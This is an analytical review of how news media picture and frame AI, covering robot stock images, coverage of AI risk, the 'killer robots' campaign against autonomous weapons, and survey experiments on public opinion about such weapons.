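The organised campaign against robot pictures is mostly about accuracy. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project based in London, commissions pictures of AI that anyone may use for free. Its supporters object to a set of clichés, which AIhub (2022), a website about AI research, listed as blue brains, white robots and "flying maths".

The project argues that pictures which liken machine intelligence to human intelligence, or show AI as a robot, give people unrealistic expectations and hide the people who build AI and are responsible for it. This argument mainly fits the misdirection hypothesis, although some of the project's allies add that the pictures feed apocalyptic fears.

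In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem compares a picture of a robot above a story about language models to a picture of a pear above a story about apples. The comparison works well for stories about chatbots but less well for those about autonomous weapons, which are physical machines. How well it works for stories about catastrophic AI risk depends on the scenario.

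AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots*, a critical guide to robot pictures, separates "inappropriate" robots from "terrible" ones, though it says the two usually overlap. Its example of an inappropriate robot is R2-D2 from *Star Wars* above an article about small and medium-sized businesses. The guide calls such mismatches harmless in themselves and often funny.

The German researchers found few mismatches between pictures and text. Only 8% of the articles about generative AI in the later period had a picture of a robot. Robots appeared most often beside articles about reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The researchers considered this largely suitable because engineers use the method to train robots. That judgment is generous, since developers also use it to train game-playing programs and chatbots. Robots also illustrated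 some articles about AI in general, though less often than in 2019. Mismatches may therefore be more common than the researchers concluded, but they are far from the universal habit that critics describe.

Editors have practical reasons for choosing clichés. The journalist who interviewed Mustaklem admitted using robots and blue code, and said AI is hard to show except through photographs of screens. AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025) blames stock-photo libraries and algorithms for recirculating the same pictures, which makes the familiar ones even easier to find. The fall in the share of robot pictures in Germany suggests that editors can stop relying on them when they have better ones to print.

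Better Images of AI offers several kinds of replacement pictures. One picture, which the Reuters Institute printed with the interview, is a collage of mirrors reflecting a variety of people, to show that AI's data comes from humans. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes a related project that teaches people to make their own pictures from digital heritage collections. The German researchers recommend that journalists avoid pictures of robots in stories about language models and consider what a menacing robot implies compared with a plain screenshot.

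These alternatives remove a false clue about what AI looks like, but they may not replace it with an accurate one, because a reader who doesn't already know how AI uses data may not understand the mirrors. The gallery is meant to improve public understanding, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by giving readers the same article with either a gallery picture or a robot. A later section covers the evidence that other pictures can change opinions about AI.

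### How often the words warn of danger

In the German newspapers, robots became a smaller share of the pictured objects after 2019, but coders found more risk. They recorded an element of risk in the headline, caption or picture for 26% of the pictures in 2019 and 39% in the later period. The share with an element of opportunity fell from 47% to just under 40%, a change that could be due to chance. A headline or caption can contain a warning even when the picture shows no robot, so the share of robots was a misleading guide to the mood of this coverage.

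Before ChatGPT, social progress was the most common frame in AI coverage in several countries. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), analysed 1,588 articles from Swiss, German, British and American newspapers published between November 2020 and November 2022. Social progress accounted for 35.5% of the frames their coders found, and most of those were favourable. The next most common were scientific and technical uncertainty (16%) and economic consequences (13.1%).

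The study combined its equivalent of the Pandora's box frame with the opposite idea, that AI will solve everything, in one category called "boon and bane". Both the human coders and the software found that this category tended to appear where scientists were speaking. Talk about salvation and doom therefore doesn't come only from journalists looking for clicks.

The software's ratings of tone differed from people's. It also ranked progress first, with 29.6%, but rated most of that coverage as unfavourable. The researchers attribute the difference to the software, which sorts articles by their vocabulary and misses the speaker's position. For example, an article about an AI system that detects cancer contains many gloomy words, even if everyone quoted in it praises the system. This is a good reason to distrust purely automatic measures of how alarming the news is.

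Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software and human checking to analyse 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The software labelled the type of situation in each sentence that mentioned AI. For instance, it would label a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images as a warning, with the artists as the speakers.

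The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise could be because the average article mentioned AI more often, 8.8 times before the release and 11.8 times after it, which gave it more chances to mention danger. The share of all labels that concerned danger is a better measure because it does not rise just because articles get longer. It increased by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Warnings in particular became three times as frequent.

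These labels identify sentences about danger, but the AI in them may be fighting the danger, as when a program detects fraud. Two people therefore read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. These percentages cover only sentences already selected for being about danger, so they don't measure how much of all AI news called AI dangerous.

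Much of the increase came from specific harms, such as fraud and abuse. Vague threats, in which a speaker warned of "AI risks" without saying what they were, also roughly doubled. One reader counted a rise from 13% to 28% of the sentences, and the other from 16% to 30.5%. A picture might matter most alongside these vague sentences, because readers have to imagine the danger for themselves.

The timing makes ChatGPT a likely cause, but Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. Prominent people were also issuing warnings in those months, and a newspaper that reports a warning adds to the count even if its own journalists are sceptical.

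### Which dangers, and in whose newspapers

News about AI risk mostly covers risks other than catastrophe. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to find and classify the harms in 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model found harms in 12,385 of them (40%), close to Ryazanov and colleagues' figures despite the different method. The table gives the percentage of these articles that mentioned each of four kinds of harm; an article could mention several.

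| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

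Economic and social harms were the most common risks in South Africa and the United States, while malicious use was the most common in the other four countries. Catastrophic risk is counted under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which had its highest shares in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). That category also includes everyday failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, so the share of articles about extinction must be lower, possibly much lower.

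Malicious use came up in 43.1% of the articles from right-wing American outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 36.1% and 24.9%, respectively. The two sides often meant different things by these harms. Right-wing outlets complained that governments or companies were making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets reported on a facial recognition error that led to the arrest of a pregnant woman.

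In stories about the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on AI that doesn't work reliably. Americans' impressions of "AI risk" may therefore depend on which outlets they read, regardless of the pictures used. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but did not count how often it appeared. Right-wing outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or roughly 460. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the results describe free news better than subscription newspapers.

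### Extinction warnings in the British press

British journalists were reporting warnings of human extinction long before ChatGPT, as in the 2014 BBC News headline "Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind". These warnings became much more frequent in 2023. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) cites an analysis by Roe and Perkins of 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. The most common theme was "impending danger" (248 headlines, or 37%). That theme is broader than extinction, and a headline is usually the most dramatic part of an article, so the figure doesn't show that a third of British AI coverage was about the end of humanity.

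Horváthová's own research, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, focuses on the extinction stories. She collected British newspaper articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release and examined how they presented the threat, who promoted the idea and whose views were missing. A trial run showed that a single event could dominate the headlines for months. It also showed that many articles with the right keywords mentioned the threat only in passing, so a keyword search would exaggerate how much the newspapers wrote about extinction.

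She argues that the press helps build myths about technology, and that news stories often refer to the same fiction that first made the threat familiar. Her method suits studying how language works in particular articles. It can't establish how common that language was, because she added articles to her sample until new ones stopped yielding new themes. She is open about her left-wing politics and criticism of corporate power, which may have influenced what she noticed.

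The articles she studied end on 30 May 2023, and Ryazanov and colleagues' end a day later. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known warning about extinction from AI, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The best-known studies of how coverage changed after ChatGPT therefore miss nearly all the coverage of that statement. Allaham and colleagues' sample includes the period after the statement, but their categories don't separate extinction from ordinary malfunctions.

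Horváthová also counts autonomous AI weapons as part of the discourse on existential risk, alongside human extinction and AI taking control. This helps her follow the language of newspapers, which sometimes merge these subjects too. It also means an article about armed drones could enter her sample without suggesting that anyone will lose control of AI.

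## How autonomous weapons have been named and pictured in the news

Human Rights Watch used the term "killer robots" in the subtitle of a November 2012 report, *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. A month earlier, it and six other groups had founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the campaign's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019). One of the six was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers who had been raising the issue since 2009. The campaign went public in April 2013 and asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them.

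Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), an account of the launch, remarked that the words "killer robots" are enough to bring the chaos of science fiction to mind. Campaigners knew about this drawback and chose the name anyway. Good Authority quotes Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, who compared the choice to advice from a character in *Game of Thrones*: if people call you a name, make it your armour. Garlasco thought it better to mention science fiction early and then move on to real weapons, since it would come up whatever the campaign called itself. Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign's strategy with those of earlier disarmament campaigns in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, and wrote that the phrase was meant to convey "a simple and dramatic message".

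Campaigners wrote "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, but with diplomats and military lawyers they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep real authority over the choice of targets. Carpenter thought the phrase "killer robots" had affected how the media covered the campaign, although her survey, described in the next section, found no sign that it frightened the public.

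The campaign's own pictures were mild. Its logo combined gears with crosshairs, and its mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham. Wareham, the coordinator, said the campaign used humour to show that its members love robots and object only to arming them. Bächle and Bareis's *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* includes campaign manga from Japan. A likeable robot probably frightens nobody, but it still encourages people to imagine the weapon as a physical robot rather than software.

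The Stop Killer Robots campaign kept its old name, but by 2021 it was stressing "digital dehumanisation", its term for machines that treat people as data. Stop Killer Robots (2021) asked states to prohibit every system that uses sensors to target people. On another page, the campaign extends the warning to policing and border control, and says that killer robots "don't just appear – we create them". That puts the responsibility on people, whereas stories of robot uprisings tend to put it on the machines.

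### Who supplied the science fiction

Greg McNeal, the Forbes writer who accused the campaign of scaremongering, objected to campaigners' use of Hollywood archetypes. Joshua Foust, another critic, blamed Hollywood itself. In a passage Carpenter quoted on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Foust argued that *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Matrix* had taught Americans that machines that act without human input will be humanity's downfall. He thought some people objected to autonomous weapons for that reason.

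Carpenter replied that science fiction is full of armed robots whom audiences like. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, kills five people in a single film. R2-D2 carries an electric shock arm, and the reprogrammed Terminator in the second *Terminator* film sacrifices itself to protect humanity. If films alone shaped opinion, Americans might just as easily have learned to trust such machines. One of her readers objected that the good robots may be good only because they kill bad ones, so the films still leave a frightening impression overall. The objection is reasonable, because Carpenter's examples show that films include favourable portrayals of armed robots but not that audiences come to share that view.

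To rebut McNeal, Carpenter relied on the order of events and on what she saw. Journalists were already using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* references in stories about autonomous weapons in 2007, six years before the campaign's launch. At the 2014 Geneva meeting, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* from the floor. According to Carpenter, the speakers who brought up science fiction wanted to dismiss the campaign's arguments as hype. Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Opinion writers also told Carpenter they were surprised and dismayed when editors illustrated their arguments with film pictures.

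In *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers rather than to campaigning organisations. She is probably right, but her evidence consists of examples, observation and interviews, and includes no count. There were also exceptions, as campaigners disowned the films but sometimes made use of the publicity. Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch, made a *Terminator* video in a private capacity in January 2013 for a legal debate on the blog Lawfare. Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, cites two articles that Wareham wrote in 2014: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch.

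Malinowski's video gave Carpenter the idea that science fiction might help opponents talk to each other. A silly film reference can make an argument less tense and remind both sides that they belong to the same rather nerdy group. For her 2016 study of science fiction's influence, she interviewed leading advocates in depth and made her own observations at campaign events.

Fiction also made it harder to establish a new norm against the weapons. At first it helped keep disarmament groups away from the issue, and the earliest statement by any such group on autonomous weapons included a defensive line about people who might dismiss the weapons as science fiction. Interviews are a good way to learn why campaigners made these choices, but they can't show how newspaper readers reacted.

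### How far the killer-robot frame spread

The largest count concerns words, not pictures. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 news sources in the United States, published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked in these for four frames:

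| Frame | How it presents AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | A replacement for human labour | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
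| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose targets without supervision | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

A computer assigned an article to the Killer Robots frame if it mentioned AI and contained a listed term such as "autonomous weapons", "slaughterbots" or "laws of war". The word "ban" close to a mention of AI also qualified an article, as did "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", so a story about superintelligence could count even if it never mentioned a weapon. The 480 occurrences therefore mix autonomous weapons with catastrophic AI risk in unknown proportions. These articles named Elon Musk, who has warned about both subjects, more often than anyone else.

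The search also missed articles. When the researchers read 250 of the AI articles in which it had found no frame, they judged that six should have had one. If that rate held for all such articles, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Six is a small number to extrapolate from, but the totals are clearly rough.

In 2015 the Killer Robots frame was almost as common as the Competition frame, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Imbrie and colleagues note that the peak coincided with a busy year for the campaign, and suggest that the film *Slaughterbots* may explain a smaller rise in 2017. They conclude that early concerns about military AI may have become less prominent, but the frame occurred 96 times in 2020, twice the average for the previous eight years (384 ÷ 8 = 48). Its share fell because articles about AI multiplied, much as the share of robots in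 German newspapers fell while their number rose.

The share of AI articles that use the Killer Robots frame also depends on which sources count as news. Three press-release services supplied 43% of the AI articles, and companies have little reason to mention killer robots in promotional material. The New York Times supplied about 3% of the AI articles but 121 of the 480 Killer Robots occurrences. By these figures, roughly 3% of its AI articles used the frame, about eight times the overall rate. The database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Verge, both of which ran film-inspired headlines about the 2014 meeting.

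Non-governmental organisations made up 4.6% of the organisations named in Killer Robots articles, compared with 31.5% for AI companies and 25% for the US government. This low share gives only weak support to Carpenter's view that the press was mainly responsible for spreading such phrases, because journalists can borrow a campaign's phrase without naming the campaign.

The researchers left "terminator" off their list of search terms because it brought in too many irrelevant articles, but the word still appeared in 71 of the 480 Killer Robots articles, or about 15%. Most of the articles didn't name the film, but the team searched only text, so any of them could have included a still from it.

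### What pictures of military AI show and leave out

*Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024) examines pictures from news stories, book covers, websites and conferences. Nadibaidze was a researcher on AutoNorms, a University of Southern Denmark project on how weapons with AI affect international norms. She did not count the pictures, so her examples show which conventions exist but not how common each one is.

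The best-known convention is to show a white or metallic humanoid holding a gun, marching in formation or pressing a nuclear button, often with red eyes or an angry expression. Many of these pictures come from stock-photo libraries, and Nadibaidze thinks the phrase "killer robots" encourages people to choose them. Some outlets print one and explain in the caption that killer robots don't look like this. Organisers of serious events use them too. At an April 2024 conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, a metallic robot cut-out stood at the entrance and a projection on the wall showed a half-human, half-robot figure.

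Academic publishers and conference organisers often illustrate military AI with blue pictures of running code, or of a soldier in a virtual-reality headset against an abstract background. Nadibaidze reports a suggestion that blue calms viewers and so encourages them to accept the technology. If so, some pictures of military AI make it look safer than it is, a possibility that critics of scaremongering rarely discuss.

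Photographs of real equipment can also mislead. Editors often take them from the US Department of Defense, whose pictures are free to use. A common choice is the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that does not count as an autonomous weapon because a person controls its attacks. Although the photograph shows realistically what a military drone looks like, it gives readers a false idea of the subject when it appears beside an article about autonomous weapons.

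Nadibaidze objects mainly to what all these pictures leave out. Armies mostly plan to have people work alongside AI, but a picture of a lone robot hides both the software, as Reynolds also complained, and the people who chose to build and use it. A loss of control then looks inevitable, when it would follow from human decisions. She also cites Russell's complaint that the Terminator makes autonomous weapons look like a future problem when armies already have them. This would affect how urgent the problem seems more than how much readers worry about it. These predictions about readers are reasonable, but Nadibaidze did not test them.

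Nadibaidze prefers images of the people behind the systems and of the soldiers and civilians the systems might harm, as well as photographs of destroyed buildings. She also prefers pictures of soldiers at computer screens to pictures of humanoids, although such photographs usually show a training exercise rather than a war. AutoNorms uses pictures from the Better Images of AI library when it can.

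Her alternatives are more accurate than a picture of the Terminator, but not neutral. Pictures of victims could shift opinion in Powell and colleagues' experiment, and a photograph of a bombed house could also turn readers against military AI, even if AI played no part in choosing the target.

### From film stills to real weapons

Some editors were avoiding pictures of film robots years ago. In August 2017, Musk and more than a hundred other technology executives published an open letter about autonomous weapons. EUobserver's *'Killer robots' are not about Terminator* joked that photo editors around the world must have enjoyed choosing a picture for the story. The caption on its own picture described a drone that could use facial recognition to strike people. By 2024, Nadibaidze had noticed many outlets replacing pictures of killer robots with more realistic ones. She cites Opinio Juris,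 an international law website that illustrated a series on military AI with soldiers, drones and fighter jets.

The films' vocabulary has lasted longer. For example, The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) is an interview with the scholar Lucy Suchman about the automation of real wars, including those in Ukraine and Gaza. All of these examples were hand-picked. Together with the Ukrainian strike drone that illustrated a report on the November 2026 talks, they make a shift towards real weapons plausible, but they can't be used to estimate what share of stories still shows a film robot.

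The Signal's introduction describes an operation in Libya in March 2020 as the first known case of killer robots being sent to hunt people. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone filled with explosives. A United Nations panel reported that its operators programmed it to attack without a data connection. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, note that the manufacturer denies this and insists that a person stays in control. A photograph would not show which mode a drone was in, and they add that this is difficult to establish afterwards.

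Arms manufacturers also supply some of the footage. The maker of the Kargu-2 put a video of it on YouTube, and the Russian firm Kalashnikov released one of a gun module in its autonomous mode, which one journalist called "a real life Terminator". Solovyeva and Hynek warn that companies may exaggerate what their weapons can do in order to sell them, or play it down to avoid criticism. An editor who uses such a video instead of a film still may be showing readers an advertisement.

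### Alarm without a treaty

According to Solovyeva and Hynek, the campaign quickly united almost two hundred organisations. Twenty-nine governments called for an outright ban between 2013 and 2019, and 4,502 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter supporting one. But no treaty resulted, and Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the alarm itself was part of the reason.

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures. Solovyeva and Hynek call it "over-securitization" when people make a problem seem far more urgent than the expert debate suggests. They think this can backfire when the problem is complicated.

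As more groups join, their claims begin to conflict, which Solovyeva and Hynek call hybridization. The Dutch peace organisation PAX said that killer robots did not yet exist, while a website called Stop Autonomous Weapons said they were already here. Some definitions required AI and others did not. These conflicts made it easier for Russia to object in 2017 that there were no working examples to discuss, and for China to object in 2018 that there was no agreed definition.

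Campaigners also link autonomous weapons to things that people already fear, a tactic Solovyeva and Hynek call grafting. Supporters of a ban compared the weapons to weapons of mass destruction and linked them to racial bias in algorithms. The link to *The Terminator* came mostly from journalists, and campaigners repeatedly rejected it. Russell said in 2022 that he had tried to talk journalists out of using the Terminator image and had "failed miserably".

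The best evidence that the Terminator films hurt the campaign against autonomous weapons comes from Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state. In 2020 he accused activists of building their message around Skynet, the films' hostile AI, because it stirred people's emotions. He asked who wouldn't oppose killer robots like that, then denied that the world was sliding towards them. The Skynet scenario was easier to rebut than the campaign's legal arguments. If other officials reasoned the same way, governments might use the images that frightened newspaper readers as an excuse to ignore those readers' concerns.

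One official's remark is weak evidence for a theory about why a treaty failed. Solovyeva and Hynek selected statements to illustrate their argument and acknowledge that their collection is not exhaustive. The Russian and Chinese objections they quote are about definitions and do not mention films, so both governments could have raised them even if the campaign had a less dramatic name. Campaigners also stigmatised landmines and cluster munitions, and won treaties against each in well under a decade. Solovyeva and Hynek attribute the different outcome to the complexity of autonomous weapons combined with their popular image, but it is hard to tell how much the image mattered when there is only one such campaign to study.

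Military interest is a simpler explanation. The United States and Russia helped to block a negotiating mandate in November 2026. Both have invested heavily in these weapons, so they would have had reason to block it whatever pictures newspapers printed. Solovyeva and Hynek recommend a less ambitious debate among experts, aimed at rules that every state could accept. Such rules might be easier to agree on, but they could leave out the weapons that the campaign most wants to ban.

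## Experiments that changed the name or the argument for autonomous weapons

The phrase "killer robots" works as a scare tactic only if it frightens people more than a drier name would. Carpenter tested this soon after the campaign launched in 2013 and reported the result on Duck of Minerva. She asked 1,000 Americans two questions through the polling company YouGov. Each question had two versions, and half the respondents saw each version.

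The robot ethicists Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprinted the survey's wording. Respondents first read that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions without a human. They then said how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous "robotic weapons" or "lethal robots", depending on the version of the question. The second question was about a proposed treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to take a life. Half the respondents read that its supporters had launched "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", and the other half read the campaign's actual name, which includes "Killer Robots".

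The wording made almost no difference. Majorities opposed the weapons and supported the campaign, and the small gaps between versions fell within the margin of error. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern rather than manufacturing it. Her experiment supports only the narrower claim that reading this phrase once in a survey adds little to people's concern. It can't show where the concern came from, because her respondents had already seen decades of robot films.

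The difference in wording was also smaller than it sounds. Only the second question used the words "killer robots", as part of an organisation's name, and Millar and Moon weren't surprised that this had no effect. Both versions of the first question also described a machine that decides to kill on its own, which is alarming whatever it is called.

With 500 people per version, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The test would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 (Cohen's d) but missed an effect of 0.1 about two times in three. Seo's average effect for adding a picture to a text was 0.11. Carpenter's result is therefore evidence against a large increase in fear, but not against a small one.

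One of Carpenter's readers had the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would make the issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. But she asked how people felt about the weapons and whether they supported a campaign. She did not ask how soon governments should act or whether the danger seemed real, so the name could have made the weapons seem more remote without changing either result.

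### Science-fiction fans

Young and Carpenter looked for a minority whom the subject affects strongly, because an average can hide such a group. Their experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised in Good Authority, varied both the label and the order of the questions. The film questions asked respondents which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots.

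Neither the label nor the order of the questions changed the average answer. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers opposed them even more strongly when the film questions came first.

Young and Carpenter may have reanalysed the 2013 answers with better statistics rather than run a second, independent test of the label. Both accounts describe a sample of 1,000 Americans, and Young and Carpenter refer to "an earlier exploratory analysis" with the same result.

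The researchers could randomise the order of the questions, but not what people had watched over the previous thirty years. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous machines. Film fans may also know more about robots. Carpenter wrote on openDemocracy that opposition in her 2013 survey was strongest among military, highly educated and well-informed people, so knowledge could explain some of the apparent influence of films.

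The effect of question order among the devoted viewers is better evidence, because the order was assigned at random. But the group was small. If it made up a tenth of the sample, each order would have had about 50 people, and a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. Researchers also choose how many films make someone a devoted viewer, and a different cut-off might change the result. The finding is plausible, since a film's title can only remind people of something they already know, but it needs to be tested on a new sample with a cut-off fixed in advance.

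When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. This is only modest evidence against the idea that films created opposition to autonomous weapons, because people don't always know where their opinions came from.

### Giving people a reason to want the weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz changed the argument but kept the same name for the weapons. His baseline group read a definition much like Carpenter's and said whether they approved of the United States developing such weapons. According to Carpenter's critique on Duck of Minerva, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

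Other groups read the same definition with a scenario added. The scenarios differed in whether the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases or attack, and in whether they were more effective than the alternatives or no more effective. This design can separate the appeal of protecting troops from the appeal of a more effective weapon.

Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, but Horowitz and Carpenter disagreed about how much. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, wrote of "significantly more public support", while Carpenter described the respondents as "somewhat less averse". She also pointed out that 50% remained strongly opposed after reading that the weapons were both necessary and effective. In the baseline group, 48% were opposed. Either the additional support came from people who would otherwise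 have been unsure, or the two figures come from different samples, since Horowitz ran two surveys. In both cases, the figures don't show that many opponents changed sides.

### Which question measures real opinion?

Carpenter and Horowitz were also arguing about law. Human Rights Watch had based part of its case for a ban on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war under which "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where no specific rule applies. Horowitz concluded from his results that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

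He had already presented survey results at the treaty talks in Geneva, as CNAS's *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) records. The philosopher Peter Asaro immediately objected, arguing in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (2015) that the questions had mixed up people's views of the weapons with their wish to protect troops. Asaro was speaking for one of the groups that founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but his objection is serious. Nearly everyone wants to protect their own country's soldiers, so almost any device will attract support if a survey question describes it as protecting them.

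Carpenter made three objections on Duck of Minerva. She thought leading questions could produce almost any answer, so a researcher who wants to know what people think should ask neutrally and let them explain. She also objected that Horowitz's scenarios offered only advantages. If she had told people about weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians, she wrote, he would have been the first to protest. Finally, she argued that conscience is about what people think is right, and that his scenarios had prompted them to think only about what is useful. In her own survey, opponents of the weapons tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect their country's forces.

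Horowitz replied that he hadn't tried to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know whether opposition would survive the arguments politicians are likely to make. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so a neutral question records a first reaction that may not last. It also doesn't separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, because a pacifist would object to any weapon. He had left out a scenario with inferior autonomous weapons because people already opposed autonomous weapons without one, but he expected it to increase opposition and thought it worth testing.

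In a comment under Horowitz's post, Carpenter said she did not object to survey experiments in general, but she thought he had asked people to set aside their consciences while they answered.

Horowitz's method is better than a neutral question for testing whether an argument can change people's answers, but worse for measuring what they think before they hear one. He was less justified in calling opinion "malleable". Someone may oppose autonomous weapons because she expects them to kill civilians, but accept them if they kill fewer. When a researcher tells her that they work better, she changes her answer without changing her values. In a pure framing effect, by contrast, people answer differently although the facts are the same.

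### Anger, guardians and the Terminator

Millar and Moon thought that any scenario could distract people from the weapon itself. To show this, they invented a survey question about using "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents could answer it without knowing what a phased cyclotron was, because they would have an opinion about terrorism.

They also warned that some words provoke emotions that affect later judgements. In an experiment they describe, Lerner and colleagues showed people a video of a bully beating up a teenager, and these people then recommended harsher punishment in an unrelated negligence case. The word "terrorist" in a survey might similarly make people want revenge and approve of any weapon that could deliver it.

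Words that make a machine seem human could have a similar effect. Millar and Moon cite an experiment in which the researcher Kate Darling asked people to crush a small, bug-like robot with a mallet. Those who had heard that the robot had a name and liked to play hesitated longer than those who had heard no story. A survey that describes a weapon as protecting troops may therefore create some sympathy for it. Pictures that give a weapon a human shape could also make it easier to like, although critics of humanoid robots in the news usually assume that the shape makes it more frightening.

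These warnings are reasonable guesses from laboratory studies. Millar and Moon acknowledge that nobody had yet shown how much such wording distorts surveys about weapons. They also partly defend Horowitz, because greater effectiveness would at least distinguish an autonomous weapon from its alternatives.

Horowitz argued that people who read about autonomous weapons with no context may imagine the robots from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Millar and Moon later called this problem with neutral questions "Terminator Bias". Carpenter's experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that her two labels produced the same answers because both groups were already thinking of a film robot. To test this, a researcher would have to give people something else to imagine, such as an ordinary-looking aircraft.

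### A choice between two drones

For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 Americans a written scenario in June 2022 about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one drone, and a computer program would choose for the other. Both drones would keep the troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents had to choose which one the commander should use.

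Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. This isn't comparable with the 38% who approved in Horowitz's baseline group, because people willing to see a weapon developed may still prefer an alternative with a human pilot. But the result suggests that the aversion doesn't depend on imagining a Terminator, since respondents had read about two aircraft that both fire missiles and overwhelmingly chose the one with a pilot.

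Three other groups also read how often each drone had misidentified civilians in earlier operations:

| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times as high | 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times as high | 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times as high | 66% |

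(The shares below the first row are calculated from the published odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who choose the autonomous drone divided by the number who don't.)

A small advantage in accuracy raised support for autonomous weapons from a tiny minority of respondents to a majority. A larger advantage added little, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. About a third of respondents still wanted a human pilot even when this meant a much higher risk of hitting civilians.

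Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios applies here too, because no group read that the autonomous drone made more mistakes. A further survey partly addresses this. Without information about accuracy, its 300 American respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. The control group had therefore probably assumed that the autonomous drone was less accurate. Many of its members gave this kind of reason for their choice, such as that AI wasn't yet good enough to tell civilians from fighters. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

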